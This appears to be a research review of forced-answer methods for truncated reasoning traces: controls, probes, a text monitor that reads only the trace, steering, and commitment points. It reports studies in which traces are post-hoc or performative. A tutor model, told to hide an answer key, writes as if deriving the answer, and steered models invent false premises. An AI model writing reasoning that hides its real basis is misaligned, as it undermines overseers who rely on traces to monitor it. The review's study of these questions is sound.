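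Sullivan and Koller designed a version for partial traces. They cut each trace before its answer, hide the problem, and ask a model to predict where the reasoning is heading. They test both the model that wrote the trace and other models, and allow brief reasoning before the prediction. This is closer to a forced answer in the middle of a trace, but a model allowed to reason first could work out an answer it would miss if it had to reply at once.

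### Why the controls cannot identify a held answer

These experiments give good evidence that the content of a trace affects the forced answer, at least late in the trace. But they can't show whether the model already held that answer at the cut or inferred it after the suffix was added.

Changing the text also changes the hidden states computed from it. Suppose a model has settled on 69 by the end of "Seven boxes of 12 pens make 84 pens." That answer is stored in the hidden states at the prefix's positions, so replacing the prefix with random tokens removes the answer along with the words. If the model has not yet done the subtraction, random tokens remove the 84 it would have subtracted from. The forced answer gets worse in both cases, so accuracy doesn't show whether the model had already settled on 69.

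Removing the question also changes the states at the trace positions, because the model now processes the same words without the question. If the forced answer stays the same, the text was enough for this model to find it. The model may still have settled on that answer earlier, when the question was in its context.

Chen and colleagues found that a pretrained version of OLMo-3.1-32B, with no instruction tuning, answered 78.3% of the AIME items correctly after a complete trace, compared with 78.0% for the tuned model. Neither version answered any correctly without a trace. The text was evidently enough for a model that had never learned to write such traces, so the tuned model's score can be explained without assuming that it already held an answer. It may still have held one when it wrote the trace.

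Even the masked traces don't show whether the model already held the answer or worked it out after reading the suffix. When the model reads "21+49 =" followed by a block character, its hidden state at the equals sign may already favour 70, because its training consists largely of predicting the next token. In that case, it would have inferred the answer from the trace and held it before reading the suffix, although the number appears nowhere in the text.

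## When the question and the trace point to different answers

On many questions, a model would reach the same answer from the question alone as from its trace, so a forced answer of 69 could have come from either. A sharper test is to make the question lead to one answer and the trace to another, so that the forced answer shows which one the model followed.

In the pens example, changing 84 to 82 in the prefix makes the trace lead to 67, while the question still leads to 69. An answer of 67 is the clearer result, because almost nothing except the altered prefix would produce it. An answer of 69 could mean that the model solved the question again, or that it read the prefix, noticed the wrong sum and corrected it.

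The test separates the effect of the question from that of the trace, but it can't show whether the model held its answer before the suffix. The experimenter also has to know what the same model answers without a trace, because if that answer matches the one in the trace, there is no conflict.

### Passing a wrong trace to a second model

Ballon and colleagues created possible conflicts by giving one model's unfinished trace to another model. They forced the first model to answer at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its trace, and kept the questions on which that answer was wrong. A second model, usually a stronger one, then received the question and the same partial trace. It either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning first.

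The rescue rate is the share of these questions that the second model gets right, and the anchoring rate is the share on which it repeats the first model's wrong answer. The two rates don't add up to 100%, because the second model can also pick a different wrong option. Each range in the table covers all the pairs of models.

| Benchmark and share of the trace | Right, answering at once | Same wrong answer, answering at once | Right, after continuing | Same wrong answer, after continuing |
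|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, 20% | 20.8–34.1% | 27.5–50.7% | 42.9–68.1% | 15.3–33.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 80% | 16.4–24.6% | 50.2–66.1% | 25.5–50.3% | 30.1–56.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, 20% | 13.9–29.5% | 28.3–42.2% | 46.4–69.4% | 14.2–23.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, 80% | 9.2–23.9% | 56.6–74.8% | 21.2–45.4% | 40.2–60.3% |

Each of the second models, when given 80% of a trace on GPQA-Diamond and forced to answer at once, repeated the wrong answer at least half the time and was right less than a quarter of the time. When allowed to continue reasoning, each was right more often and repeated the wrong answer less often. So the forced answer was often not the one the second model would have reached by reasoning further from the same text.

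The second model did not write the trace, so it can't have settled on the wrong answer while writing it. If it repeats that answer because of what it read, the text of the trace was enough to produce it. The text is then also enough to explain the first model's forced answer without reference to its internal states, though the first model may still have held the wrong answer when the trace was cut.

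### What the second model would have answered without the trace

Some of these repeated answers may have nothing to do with the trace. Exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and two models may choose the same one when they see only the question. Measuring the effect of the trace requires the second model's answers to the same questions without reasoning, which Ballon and colleagues do not report for this subset.

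Their no-reasoning accuracy on all of GPQA-Diamond is a poor substitute for accuracy on the questions in the transfer experiment, which keeps only those the first model got wrong. These are probably harder for the second model too. Suppose the second model gets 42.5% of all questions right without a trace, and the first model's forced answer is wrong on half of them. The second model might get 55% of the questions the first model answered correctly and 30% of the others, or 65% and 20%. If it gets 22% of those others right with the borrowed trace, the trace has lowered its accuracy on them by 8 points in the first case and raised it by 2 points in the second.

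Random guessing is another rough baseline. A model that picked one of four options at random would be right 25% of the time and repeat the first model's wrong answer equally often. At 80% of the trace, the second model in every pair was right less than 25% of the time and repeated the wrong answer at least twice as often. On MMLU-Pro, random picks would repeat the wrong answer about 10% of the time, but the actual rate was at least 56.6%. Shared mistakes would have to be very common to account for all of this.

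The rise in repeated answers between 20% and 80% of the trace also suggests that the trace has an effect. On MMLU-Pro, the ranges for immediate answers do not overlap. But the set of questions changes between the two cuts. At 20%, it includes many that the first model would go on to solve, while the questions it still gets wrong at 80% tend to be harder and may have more tempting wrong options. Following the same questions across both cuts would remove this problem.

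The rescue rates don't establish Ballon and colleagues' conclusion that incorrect traces contain useful information that a stronger model can recover. A strong model that continues from the first fifth of a bad trace can start the problem again, and it might do just as well without the trace. These models got between 49.0% and 73.1% of GPQA-Diamond right with full traces of their own, not far from the 42.9% to 68.1% they scored after continuing from 20% of a wrong trace. The sets of questions differ, so this comparison is loose too, but it gives no sign that the bad trace helped.

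### Why a borrowed trace may behave differently

Researchers mostly force answers from a model's own trace, and a trace from another model may have more or less influence. Ballon and colleagues selected questions that the first model answered wrongly from its own prefix, and they took the most probable option without sampling, so that model would repeat the wrong answer every time if given the same prefix again. The drop to between 50% and 66% for a second model therefore reflects every difference between the two models, including the second model's greater ability to answer from the question.

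The text may also be unfamiliar to the second model. Ballon and colleagues transferred traces as plain text, which the second model split into its own tokens, and they converted the reasoning markers when a trace passed from a Qwen model to a GPT-OSS one. The second model might have defined terms differently or never taken the approach that led to the mistake, so it might rely on this text less than on its own. It might instead rely on it more, since the trace may use a method that the second model would not have used and cannot check in one pass.

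The forcing suffix for the Qwen models favours the trace because it includes the statement that the model has to give the solution "based on the thinking directly now", which amounts to an instruction to follow the prefix. Ballon and colleagues found similar results with a suffix that only closed the reasoning section, but they report that check for models reading their own traces, where the question and trace seldom conflict so directly. The suffix for the GPT-OSS models contains no such instruction.

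A trace can also conflict with itself. *Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) found that altering the result at the end of a trace can lead a reasoning model to ignore the correct steps before it. A forced answer late in a trace may therefore reflect only the last number stated there.

But the last words of the trace don't always decide the answer. Kou and colleagues print an example in which a model considers whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. The trace first concludes that the answer would be yes, then shifts toward no, and is cut off just after "maybe the answer is No". The forced answer was yes. The model also answered yes with an empty trace, so its forced answer may have followed from the question or from the trace's earlier conclusion. This is a single example, which Kou and colleagues include to show their prompt format.

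### Early answers that match neither the start nor the end

Their main experiment, on how models interpret "some", produced a conflict between the question and the trace without anyone altering a trace. They call the "not all" reading pragmatic and the strict reading literal. They stopped new runs after a fixed number of tokens, and they also forced answers from successive prefixes of completed traces, using 300 sentences with "some" and three traces for each.

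With an empty trace, Qwen3.5-9B gave the pragmatic reading 35.9% of the time. This rate rose to 57.1% after 32 tokens and fell to 0.0% at the end of the trace. The older Qwen3-8B's rate also rose and then fell, from 35.8% with an empty trace to 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% at the end.

The early answers should have stayed near 36% if the models had been solving the question again at every cut, or been near zero if they had already held their final answers. The rise in the middle fits neither account, so something in the first few dozen tokens seems to have changed the answer.

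Kou and colleagues call this pattern "entertain, then cancel", meaning that the model first takes up the everyday reading and later rejects it. The model may have adopted a provisional reading at that point. But if the trace opens with "Some usually suggests not all", a model made to answer after that sentence could infer "not all" from the text without having settled on any reading. If left to continue, it would go on to the literal meaning. In either case, the early answer is a poor guide to what the model will conclude.

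The Qwen3.5-9B figures exclude almost two-thirds of the traces, and those that remain may not be typical. Kou and colleagues dropped any trace that gave an invalid answer at one or more of the cuts, which removed 1,163 traces and left 637. When the model fails to answer after 32 tokens, as it often does, it may have been about to continue reasoning. The traces in which it does answer could be those where the opening words happen to suggest a reading. They treat this curve as indicative only and base their claim on models with nearly complete data, such as Qwen3-8B.

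For Qwen3-8B, the early rise is 16.2 points (95% interval 12.8 to 19.8), so chance is unlikely to explain it. The question's wording is a more likely explanation. "Yes" is the pragmatic answer in the yes/no format, so a drift towards saying yes early in the trace would look like a change of interpretation. When Kou and colleagues separately compared full thinking with none on a reversed question, where "No" was the pragmatic answer, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's share of pragmatic answers by 22.7 points instead of lowering it. A three-way choice without yes or no still showed a shift towards the literal reading, but that comparison covers only the start and end of reasoning, not the rise in between.

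The pattern also varies across models. Qwen3-32B showed the later fall without the early rise. Skywork-OR1, another open reasoning model, became more literal within 32 tokens and stayed at that level.

Kou and colleagues report that 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces gave a pragmatic answer at some early prefix and a literal one at the end. This criterion is easy to meet, because one pragmatic answer at any of up to eight prefixes is enough. If a model gave pragmatic answers at random only 10% of the time, 57% of traces would contain at least one in eight tries. The average curves are better evidence of a change.

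The method of reading the answer matters as well. On a different set of sentences, about pairs such as "good" and "excellent", 44.1% of Qwen3.5-9B's sampled answers were pragmatic after 32 tokens. Kou and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the two options directly, using

L = log [p(pragmatic) / p(literal)]

which is negative when the literal option is more probable. The average moved from −2.13 with an empty trace to −1.17 after 32 tokens. A value of −1.17 corresponds to a probability of about 24% for the pragmatic option, if those were the only two. So two ways of forcing an answer from the same prefix gave quite different pictures of how far the model leaned towards the pragmatic reading.

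### When the prompt already contains the answer

In these experiments, the question had to be solved or interpreted. A prompt may also include the answer, for example in a teacher's notes or a retrieved document. A forced answer can then be correct from the first word because the model copies the answer from the prompt.

*Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 GSM8K problems. It used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that writes explanations when asked but is not a reasoning model. The model explained each problem under three conditions: with the question alone, with a private note giving the correct answer, and with a note giving an answer that was one too high. Both notes came with instructions to write as if deriving the answer from the problem.

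They then cut the explanations at five points and forced an answer of at most eight tokens. For the explanations written with a correct note, they did this twice, once with the note still in the prompt and once with the note removed but the explanation kept word for word.

| Explanation and prompt at the forced answer | Correct with no explanation | Correct after 10% | Correct after the whole explanation |
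|---|---|---|---|
| Written with the question alone | 11.6% | 11.3% | 78.4% |
| Written with the correct note, note still visible | 99.8% | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| Written with the correct note, note removed | 11.6% | 12.6% | 89.6% |

When Shen and colleagues removed the note, the first tenth of the explanation was hardly more useful than the opening of an ordinary explanation. The forced answers given with the note visible could therefore mislead someone into thinking that this first tenth already contained the solution. In one problem about bottles of sunscreen, the model gave the correct answer of 4 from every prefix while the note was visible, but only from the complete explanation after it was removed.

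A no-reasoning baseline with the same prompt would have revealed this. The 99.8% in the first column shows that the model needed no explanation. A baseline without the note would have made the explanation appear to add almost 90 points. The same risk arises with hints, worked examples and any other material that a model can still see when it has to answer.

Removing the note, like removing the question, tests only what can be learned from the words, not what the model's internal state contained when it wrote them.

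The wrong notes created a conflict between the prompt and the working. The model's final answer was correct on 61.3% of problems, down from 78.2% with the question alone. Of the 387 incorrect responses, 272 ended with the number from the note. The model therefore gave the note's answer in about 27% of all cases, and in most of the others it reached the right answer despite the note.

Early forced answers seem to have followed the note much more often than finished responses did. With the wrong note visible, only 5.1% of forced answers were correct after a tenth of the explanation, less than half the rate for ordinary explanations. Shen and colleagues do not report how many of the incorrect answers repeated the note. But if the model copied wrong notes as readily as correct ones, it gave the note's number in nearly every early forced answer and in only about a quarter of its finished responses.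 An early forced answer would then reflect what the model could read in its prompt and would poorly predict its final answer.

This is one small model, and Shen and colleagues told it to hide the note and work towards an answer. A reasoning model free to mention the note might follow it more openly or check it against its own working.

### Truncated reasoning that seems worse than none

If an unfinished trace can pull a model away from an answer it would otherwise get right, truncated reasoning might do worse overall than no reasoning. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) report this result in *Broken Chains*. They measured how many tokens GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 each used without a limit, then allowed each model 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. In a no-reasoning condition, they used the system prompt to instruct the model to output only its final answer.

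On AIME problems at the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 53% right in the no-reasoning condition and 17% with truncated reasoning. At the 30% limit, the figures were 47% and 7%. Gemini got 67% without reasoning and 17% with reasoning at the 10% limit. Grok was the exception, getting 83% right at the same limit. Su and colleagues suggest that a broken chain misleads a model by leaving it in an inconsistent state, with premises it has stated but not resolved.

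But a token limit doesn't force a model to answer. Su and colleagues describe no suffix that closes the reasoning and prompts for an answer, so a model that reached the limit in the middle of a calculation may have returned none. They score responses by exact match with the correct answer and don't say how many contained no answer. A response without an answer would count as a mistake, although the partial reasoning had not led the model to a wrong answer.

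The scores fit missing answers well. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0% on AIME at the 10% limit, as they would if they were cut off before answering. If a partial trace had misled them, they should still have been right occasionally. Gemini also fell to 0% at the 30% and 50% limits when it had to reason in ordinary language, but it scored 43% and 47% when it reasoned in code. Su and colleagues propose that an unfinished loop still conveys what a program is meant to do. But they got the answers in the code condition by running the program, and a half-written program usually won't run, so the correct answers probably came from programs that Gemini finished within the limit.

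The no-reasoning scores also look doubtful, because 53% on AIME is very high for a model that answers immediately. In Chen and colleagues' test without a trace, the closely related DeepSeek-V3.1 came near that score only when it could reply freely, so DeepSeek-V3.2 may have reasoned in its replies despite the instruction. If so, *Broken Chains* compares reasoning that reached an answer with reasoning that often did not.

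All these percentages are close to multiples of 1/30, so each probably comes from 30 problems. The gap between 53% and 17% would then be 16 correct answers against 5, which is too large to attribute to chance, but its cause is uncertain.

Other work shows that missing answers can be common enough to matter. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later model from the same company, gave no answer to 51.2% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam because it used up 16,000 tokens in hidden reasoning before it began to answer. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), 99.0% of the GSM8K responses that finished within 512 tokens were right, compared with 31.8% of those that hit the limit. With a 128-token limit, nearly all the truncated responses lacked an answer.

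*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) provides the most useful comparison, because it scores the same stopped runs in two ways. Qwen3-14B reasoned for up to 512 tokens on each of 500 MMLU-Pro questions. Only 18.2% of the runs finished with the right answer within that limit. When the researchers closed the reasoning of the unfinished runs and read the most probable option, accuracy rose to 59.7%. The same model got 50.4% right with no reasoning. Short reasoning was therefore about 9 points better than none with forced answers, but would have looked about 32 points worse if unfinished runs had been counted as wrong.

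That comparison uses multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick an option without finishing its calculation. Truncated reasoning may help less on problems with open answers. Even so, *Your Models Have Thought Enough* found that models forced to answer from the first half of their reasoning solved about three-quarters of the problems they had solved with their full reasoning.

Missing answers are therefore the more likely explanation for most of the gap in *Broken Chains*, although Su and colleagues' results can't rule out that some unfinished chains misled the models. They could start by counting the blank responses. They could then add a forcing suffix to the same truncated traces and compare the answers with replies from an empty trace that are too short to contain any working.

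## Checking forced answers against continuations and internal states

When a stopped model returns an answer, two other measurements from the same prefix can help the experimenter find out how that answer relates to the reasoning it replaced. The experimenter can let the model finish its reasoning many times to see which final answers it tends to reach. A probe can show what the model's internal state encodes before the forcing suffix is added. The two results can differ, because a model may reliably reach an answer that its state does not yet encode.

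### Where the trace is heading

An early experiment compared continuations with forced answers in Qwen1.5 models, which had up to 14 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning. The models answered elementary mathematics questions with three options. The experimenter saved one chain of thought per question and sampled ten new continuations from the end of each sentence. To force an answer, the experimenter added "... The answer is" to the same sentences.

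In every model except the smallest, when the original chain was right, nearly all the continuations were right too, wherever they started. Forced answers were right much less often. Even 60% to 80% of the way through a chain, they were barely more accurate than at the start, and none of these models could answer more than half the questions without a chain.

A forced answer can therefore differ from the answer that the model reaches in almost every continuation. After "Seven boxes of 12 pens make 84 pens", all ten continuations might end at 69 because the model subtracts reliably, even though nothing in its state encodes 69 yet. A concentrated continuation distribution q_t shows that the model solves the question reliably, but not that it already holds the answer.

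This also limits what a match between q_t and the forced-answer distribution p_t can show. The two should agree if the model already holds an answer, but also if the question is easy enough to solve again after the suffix. A mismatch is more informative. For example, if the continuations split evenly between 69 and 72 but the forced answer is 69 with 95% probability, the forced answer makes the outcome look far more settled than it is.

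Continuations can also show where a chain went wrong. When the original Qwen1.5 chain got a question wrong, the larger models often reached the right answer by continuing from an early sentence but seldom from a late one, so the mistake probably lay between the two.

Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute. Ten continuations from each step of a 200-step trace would mean 2,000 runs for one question, many of them long, and ten samples per step still give a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

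### Probes, forced answers and a text monitor

Boppana and colleagues point out that resampling can take too much compute for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They trained probes instead and compared them with forced answers and with a monitor, a second language model that was given only the text. They mainly studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B, and tested the probes on 528 questions from MMLU-Redux and 157 from GPQA-Diamond.

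A probe that used the hidden state at a single token predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux 32% of the time, little better than chance. The team therefore used an attention probe, which combines the hidden states from all positions in the prefix and learns how much weight to give each one. Its accuracy was 88%, averaged over all positions in the trace. Probes trained on MMLU-Redux also worked on GPQA-Diamond without further training, but their accuracy was lower, at 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS-120B.

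Boppana and colleagues calculated a performativity rate to summarise how far the text lagged behind. They divided each trace into twentieths, measured how fast each method's accuracy rose, and took the difference between the text monitor's rise and that of the probe or forced answer. A rate near zero means that the monitor's accuracy rose about as fast as the other method's.

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
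|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's results differ very clearly between the two benchmarks. The difference is smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, whose rates on GPQA-Diamond were still a little over half of those on MMLU-Redux. Describing the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond as genuine therefore fits DeepSeek-R1 much better than GPT-OSS-120B.

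The forced-answer rate depends heavily on where the accuracy curves start. Suppose forced answers rise from 75% to 100% accuracy over a trace while the monitor rises from 25% to 100%. The gains are 25 and 75 points, so the rate is about 0.5, which is the forced answer's lead at the start. An answer forced at the start is the no-reasoning baseline, so DeepSeek-R1's 0.505 on MMLU-Redux may mostly reflect how many of those questions it can answer without a trace, by whatever method.

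The monitor cannot correct for this because it was instructed not to solve the question. That restriction makes sense for measuring what the text discloses. A second model that was free to solve the question might have matched the forced answers from the first step, but the match would not show what DeepSeek-R1 believed.

The probes are better evidence because they read the model's internal state before any suffix is added. On MMLU-Redux, they predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer well above chance while the model was still reading the question. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. In one of these traces, on the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

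The text of the traces gives some independent support for the probes. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark the steps at which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in the consistently confident traces and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. The probes seem to track something that affects how the model writes. But the abstract's claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe is too strong for a twofold difference. The timing of individual steps also did not reliably match changes in the probe's confidence.

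In a summary of their work, Boppana and colleagues write that they do not use "performative" to imply that the model is deceptive. Training rewards traces that lead to correct answers, and a trace can lead to a correct answer without showing when the model reached it.

### Where forced answers fall behind the probes

The same team tested four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU-Redux. As the traces went on, the probes became better at predicting the final answer, but the forced answers did not, so the gap between the two methods grew. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace.

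None of the three accounts of a forced answer predicts this decline. If the model reports a held answer, or infers one from an ever longer trace, its forced answers should come closer to its final answer as it nears the end. If it solves the question again each time, they should stay equally close throughout. Something about the interruption itself seems to have interfered with the forced answers.

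Boppana and colleagues tentatively blame the "off-policy" prompt: the suffix puts the model in a position it would not have reached on its own, since a model trained to reason at length seldom closes its reasoning in the middle of a calculation. They also suggest that the 14-billion-parameter model may have relied too much on whatever it was working on when they stopped it. If it was examining option C, for example, it might answer C even though it was about to reject that option.

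Forced answers could also reflect a formatting problem, like the one that biased Qwen3-8B towards option A in the experiments by Ballon and colleagues. To test this, an experimenter could compare several suffixes at the same cuts, including one copied from how the model normally ends its traces. If forced answers recovered with the familiar ending, the off-policy explanation would look much stronger.

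The gap does not prove that the probes found answers the models already held. Probes have an advantage because they are trained on many traces with known endings, while forced answering involves no such training. A probe could learn that certain phrases, encoded in the hidden states, tend to precede a particular choice. Most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model also gave poor probes, and the published comparison uses the best layer, which makes the method look somewhat better.

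### What agreement between the two can show

Two accurate methods will often agree, whatever their relationship, so if a probe and a forced answer both give 69, that does not show that the model held 69 and then reported it. If each method predicts the final answer 90% of the time on four-option questions, and their errors are unrelated, they will still agree on about 81% of questions.

The probe and the forced answer also draw on the same information. If the model stored the answer while reading an easy question, the probe can detect it, but the model may still recompute the answer at the suffix positions instead of retrieving it.

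The probe may itself compute part of the answer. Boppana and colleagues trained an otherwise identical attention probe on random labels. It scored only 28%, and they concluded that the real probe reads out information without extra computation. The control doesn't establish this, because random labels contain nothing that would help on new questions, so a probe trained on them would fail however much it could compute.

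A more demanding control would run the question and prefix through a different model and train the same kind of probe on that model's states to predict DeepSeek-R1's answer. If the new probe did as well as the original, the original's success would not require information found only in DeepSeek-R1's states. If it did worse, and the second model was just as capable, the difference would suggest that DeepSeek-R1's states contain information about its answer beyond what is in the text.

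It also helps to look at cases where both methods give an answer that the model later abandons. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3. The probe initially favoured the correct option for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model worked through the choices. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed to another option. If a forced answer before step 38 had also given the Python 2 option, training the probe on final answers would not easily explain the match, because the model's final answer was different.

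In their comparison, neither method was consistently better at predicting the final answer. When the two methods disagreed early in DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, the forced answer matched the final answer more often than the probe's prediction did. For GPT-OSS-120B on the same benchmark, the probe's prediction matched more often. The extra computation after the suffix could explain the DeepSeek-R1 result, but so could an imperfect probe.

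### Answers decoded before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide the most direct evidence for held answers in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They looked for the final answer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, then tried to change it by altering the model's internal state.

The experiments used five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models reason when asked but have no special training for it. They answered four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

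Their probe is very simple. They averaged the hidden states of the training questions that the model went on to answer with "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its hidden state and w. Success was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The letter that stood for "yes" was randomised so that the probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for A or B.

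They also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, or with an edited version that implied the opposite answer, and counted how often the model's answer changed. Each range in the table covers the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
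| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On questions about anachronisms and social acceptability, the probe could read the answer almost perfectly before the model began reasoning. This makes sense for a sentence that places an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, because understanding the sentence is nearly enough to answer the question. Cox and colleagues suggest that the probe detects a general concept such as "anachronistic" rather than a label such as "my answer is yes". When interpreting a forced answer, such a concept is close enough to a held answer.

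But a model may still change an answer it already holds. Misleading reasoning overturned at least half of the anachronism answers in every model, even though the probe had detected them almost without error. An experimenter could therefore detect an answer at the start, force the same answer there, and still wrongly predict what the model would answer after its reasoning was altered.

Logical deduction gives the clearest hint of solving again. For the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, the probe's AUC was only about 0.7, yet none of the 50 answers tested in each model changed when an ellipsis replaced the reasoning. The models could evidently produce the answer when asked, although the probe could barely detect it beforehand. They may have worked it out at the tokens after the ellipsis, but a more complex probe might have found an answer that this one missed. The prompts also contained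 worked examples with reasoning, which may have made it easier to answer immediately.

### Steering the answer

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the direction w affects the response, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the hidden state at every generated token. Pushing towards the wrong answer often changed the response, and more often than an equal push in a random direction at right angles to w. The difference was largest in the two biggest models.

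In one example, steering led a model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to claim that he was a basketball player and draw the conclusion that followed. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the model gave the opposite answer. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a premise to fit the steered answer takes intact reasoning, so steering had not destroyed the model's ability to reason. They also argue that the cases of correct reasoning are evidence against another explanation, that steering changes the answer only by changing what the model writes beforehand.

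The invented premises are some evidence of intact reasoning, but many of the steered traces contained poor reasoning. The judge model classified a random sample of 200 traces twice. In the first round, it judged that 108 had a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, while only 47 had a false premise and a valid conclusion. Strong steering along random directions also flipped up to about half of the answers, as expected if the model were guessing. The advantage of w over random directions is therefore stronger evidence than the invented premises.

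Another problem, which Cox and colleagues acknowledge, is that they steered the tokens of the final answer as well as the reasoning, so the intervention may have changed the choice of "yes" or "no" at the last moment. They also did not steer the hidden states of the prompt, so the information the probe had found there was still available. The experiment overrode that information without showing whether the model normally relies on it.

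An experimenter could test a forced answer directly by removing the w component from the hidden states of the question and prefix, leaving the suffix alone, and checking whether the answer changes. A change would suggest that the suffix positions read a stored answer. If the answer stayed the same, the model might have solved the question again or read another copy of the answer.

The results also carry over poorly to GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The probe worked well only on anachronisms, with an AUC above 0.9, and steering had a negligible effect even there. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models determine more of their answers within the trace. This evidence covers only one model and one steering method, but it is a reason not to assume that reasoning models hold answers in the same way.

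### Traces that start without a guess

A model most plausibly holds an answer before reasoning when the question is easy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* focused on harder questions by dropping every trace whose question the model could answer correctly with an empty trace. It covered GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond.

The experimenters forced an answer after each sentence and sorted the results into three stages. A result is a no-guess if the model's confidence in the forced answer is below a threshold, a mid-guess if the model is confident but the answer differs from its final one, and a final-guess if the model is confident and the answer matches. This improves on recording only the most probable answer, because it doesn't count a low-confidence answer as a guess.

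The threshold needs some care, though. If c₀ is the model's confidence with an empty trace and c_n its confidence after the complete trace, the threshold is

τ = c₀ + ½(c_n − c₀)

This threshold is always above c₀ when confidence rises over the trace, so nearly every trace starts in the no-guess stage by definition. If a model began with 70% confidence in a wrong answer and ended with 98% confidence in the right one, the threshold would be 84%, and the wrong answer would count as no guess.

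The sudden changes later in the trace are more informative. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The experimenters call the sentence with the largest rise the "commitment boundary". It came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's traces and 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B's, depending on the benchmark.

The prefix must usually have contributed to these rises, since the model had failed to get the right answer from the question alone. But a rise could mean either that the model had decided on an answer or that the text now contained enough to work the answer out. In the pens trace, confidence in 69 would probably jump after the sentence "84 − 15 = 69", because a model then only has to copy the result.

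A confident forced answer does not show that the model has committed to it. Many GPT-OSS-20B traces passed through at least one mid-guess, a confident answer that the model later dropped, and these traces were more than twice as long on average as those that went straight to the final answer. Separate traces for the same MATH-500 problem tended to share their mid-guesses, so these are unlikely to be random products of the suffix. They may reflect attractive mistakes or intermediate values that the model reaches on most attempts.

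The experimenters then trained a probe to recognise the three stages from hidden states, without forcing an answer. On MATH-500, it detected the boundary in 92% of GPT-OSS-20B's traces and signalled it too early in 6%. To do this, the probe has to distinguish some confident answers that will last from others that won't, which is impossible from the forced answer alone.

However, the probe's labels came from forced answers, so its success can't independently confirm that forced answers reveal a commitment. The experimenters say the probe may inherit biases from the method. A similar problem arose in the early Qwen1.5 experiment. Probes trained to predict forced answers looked promising, but they turned out to have learned the models' preferences for different option letters at different sentences. A stage probe can't fail in exactly that way, but it could learn cues such as the wording of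 a conclusion.

The experimenters acknowledge that the suffix is "a soft intervention" that pushes the model to commit when it might have continued to deliberate. Their boundary describes the answer the model would give if stopped, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests.

### Answers fixed before the text announces them

In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) followed forced answers over much longer traces. Lorup mainly aimed to train Qwen3.5-9B to reason more briefly, but also measured when the model's answers stopped changing. Lorup forced an answer every 2,048 tokens and called an answer fixed at the first point from which all later forced answers matched the final one.

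On a set of 1,276 hard problems, 54% of the original model's reasoning came after that point, compared with 64% on a broader set of 2,275 problems. Across both sets, half of the traces had a fixed answer within the first 36% of their reasoning.

Lorup also searched the traces for explicit statements of an answer, such as "the answer is", a boxed result, or a sentence declaring an option correct. Only 30% to 61% of traces, depending on the model and the problems, contained a stable statement before the end. Only 5% to 11% of the tokens came after these statements. Lorup concludes from this that the model would give its final answer long before writing it down as a conclusion.

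This is true as a description of forced answers, but it is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. A trace that contains "84 − 15 = 69" already includes the answer, but the search would not count that line because it isn't an explicit conclusion. The forced answers might have become stable as soon as the result appeared in the text. Comparing the point where they became stable with the first appearance of the value, as well as with the first explicit conclusion, would separate late announcements from answers that were absent from the text.

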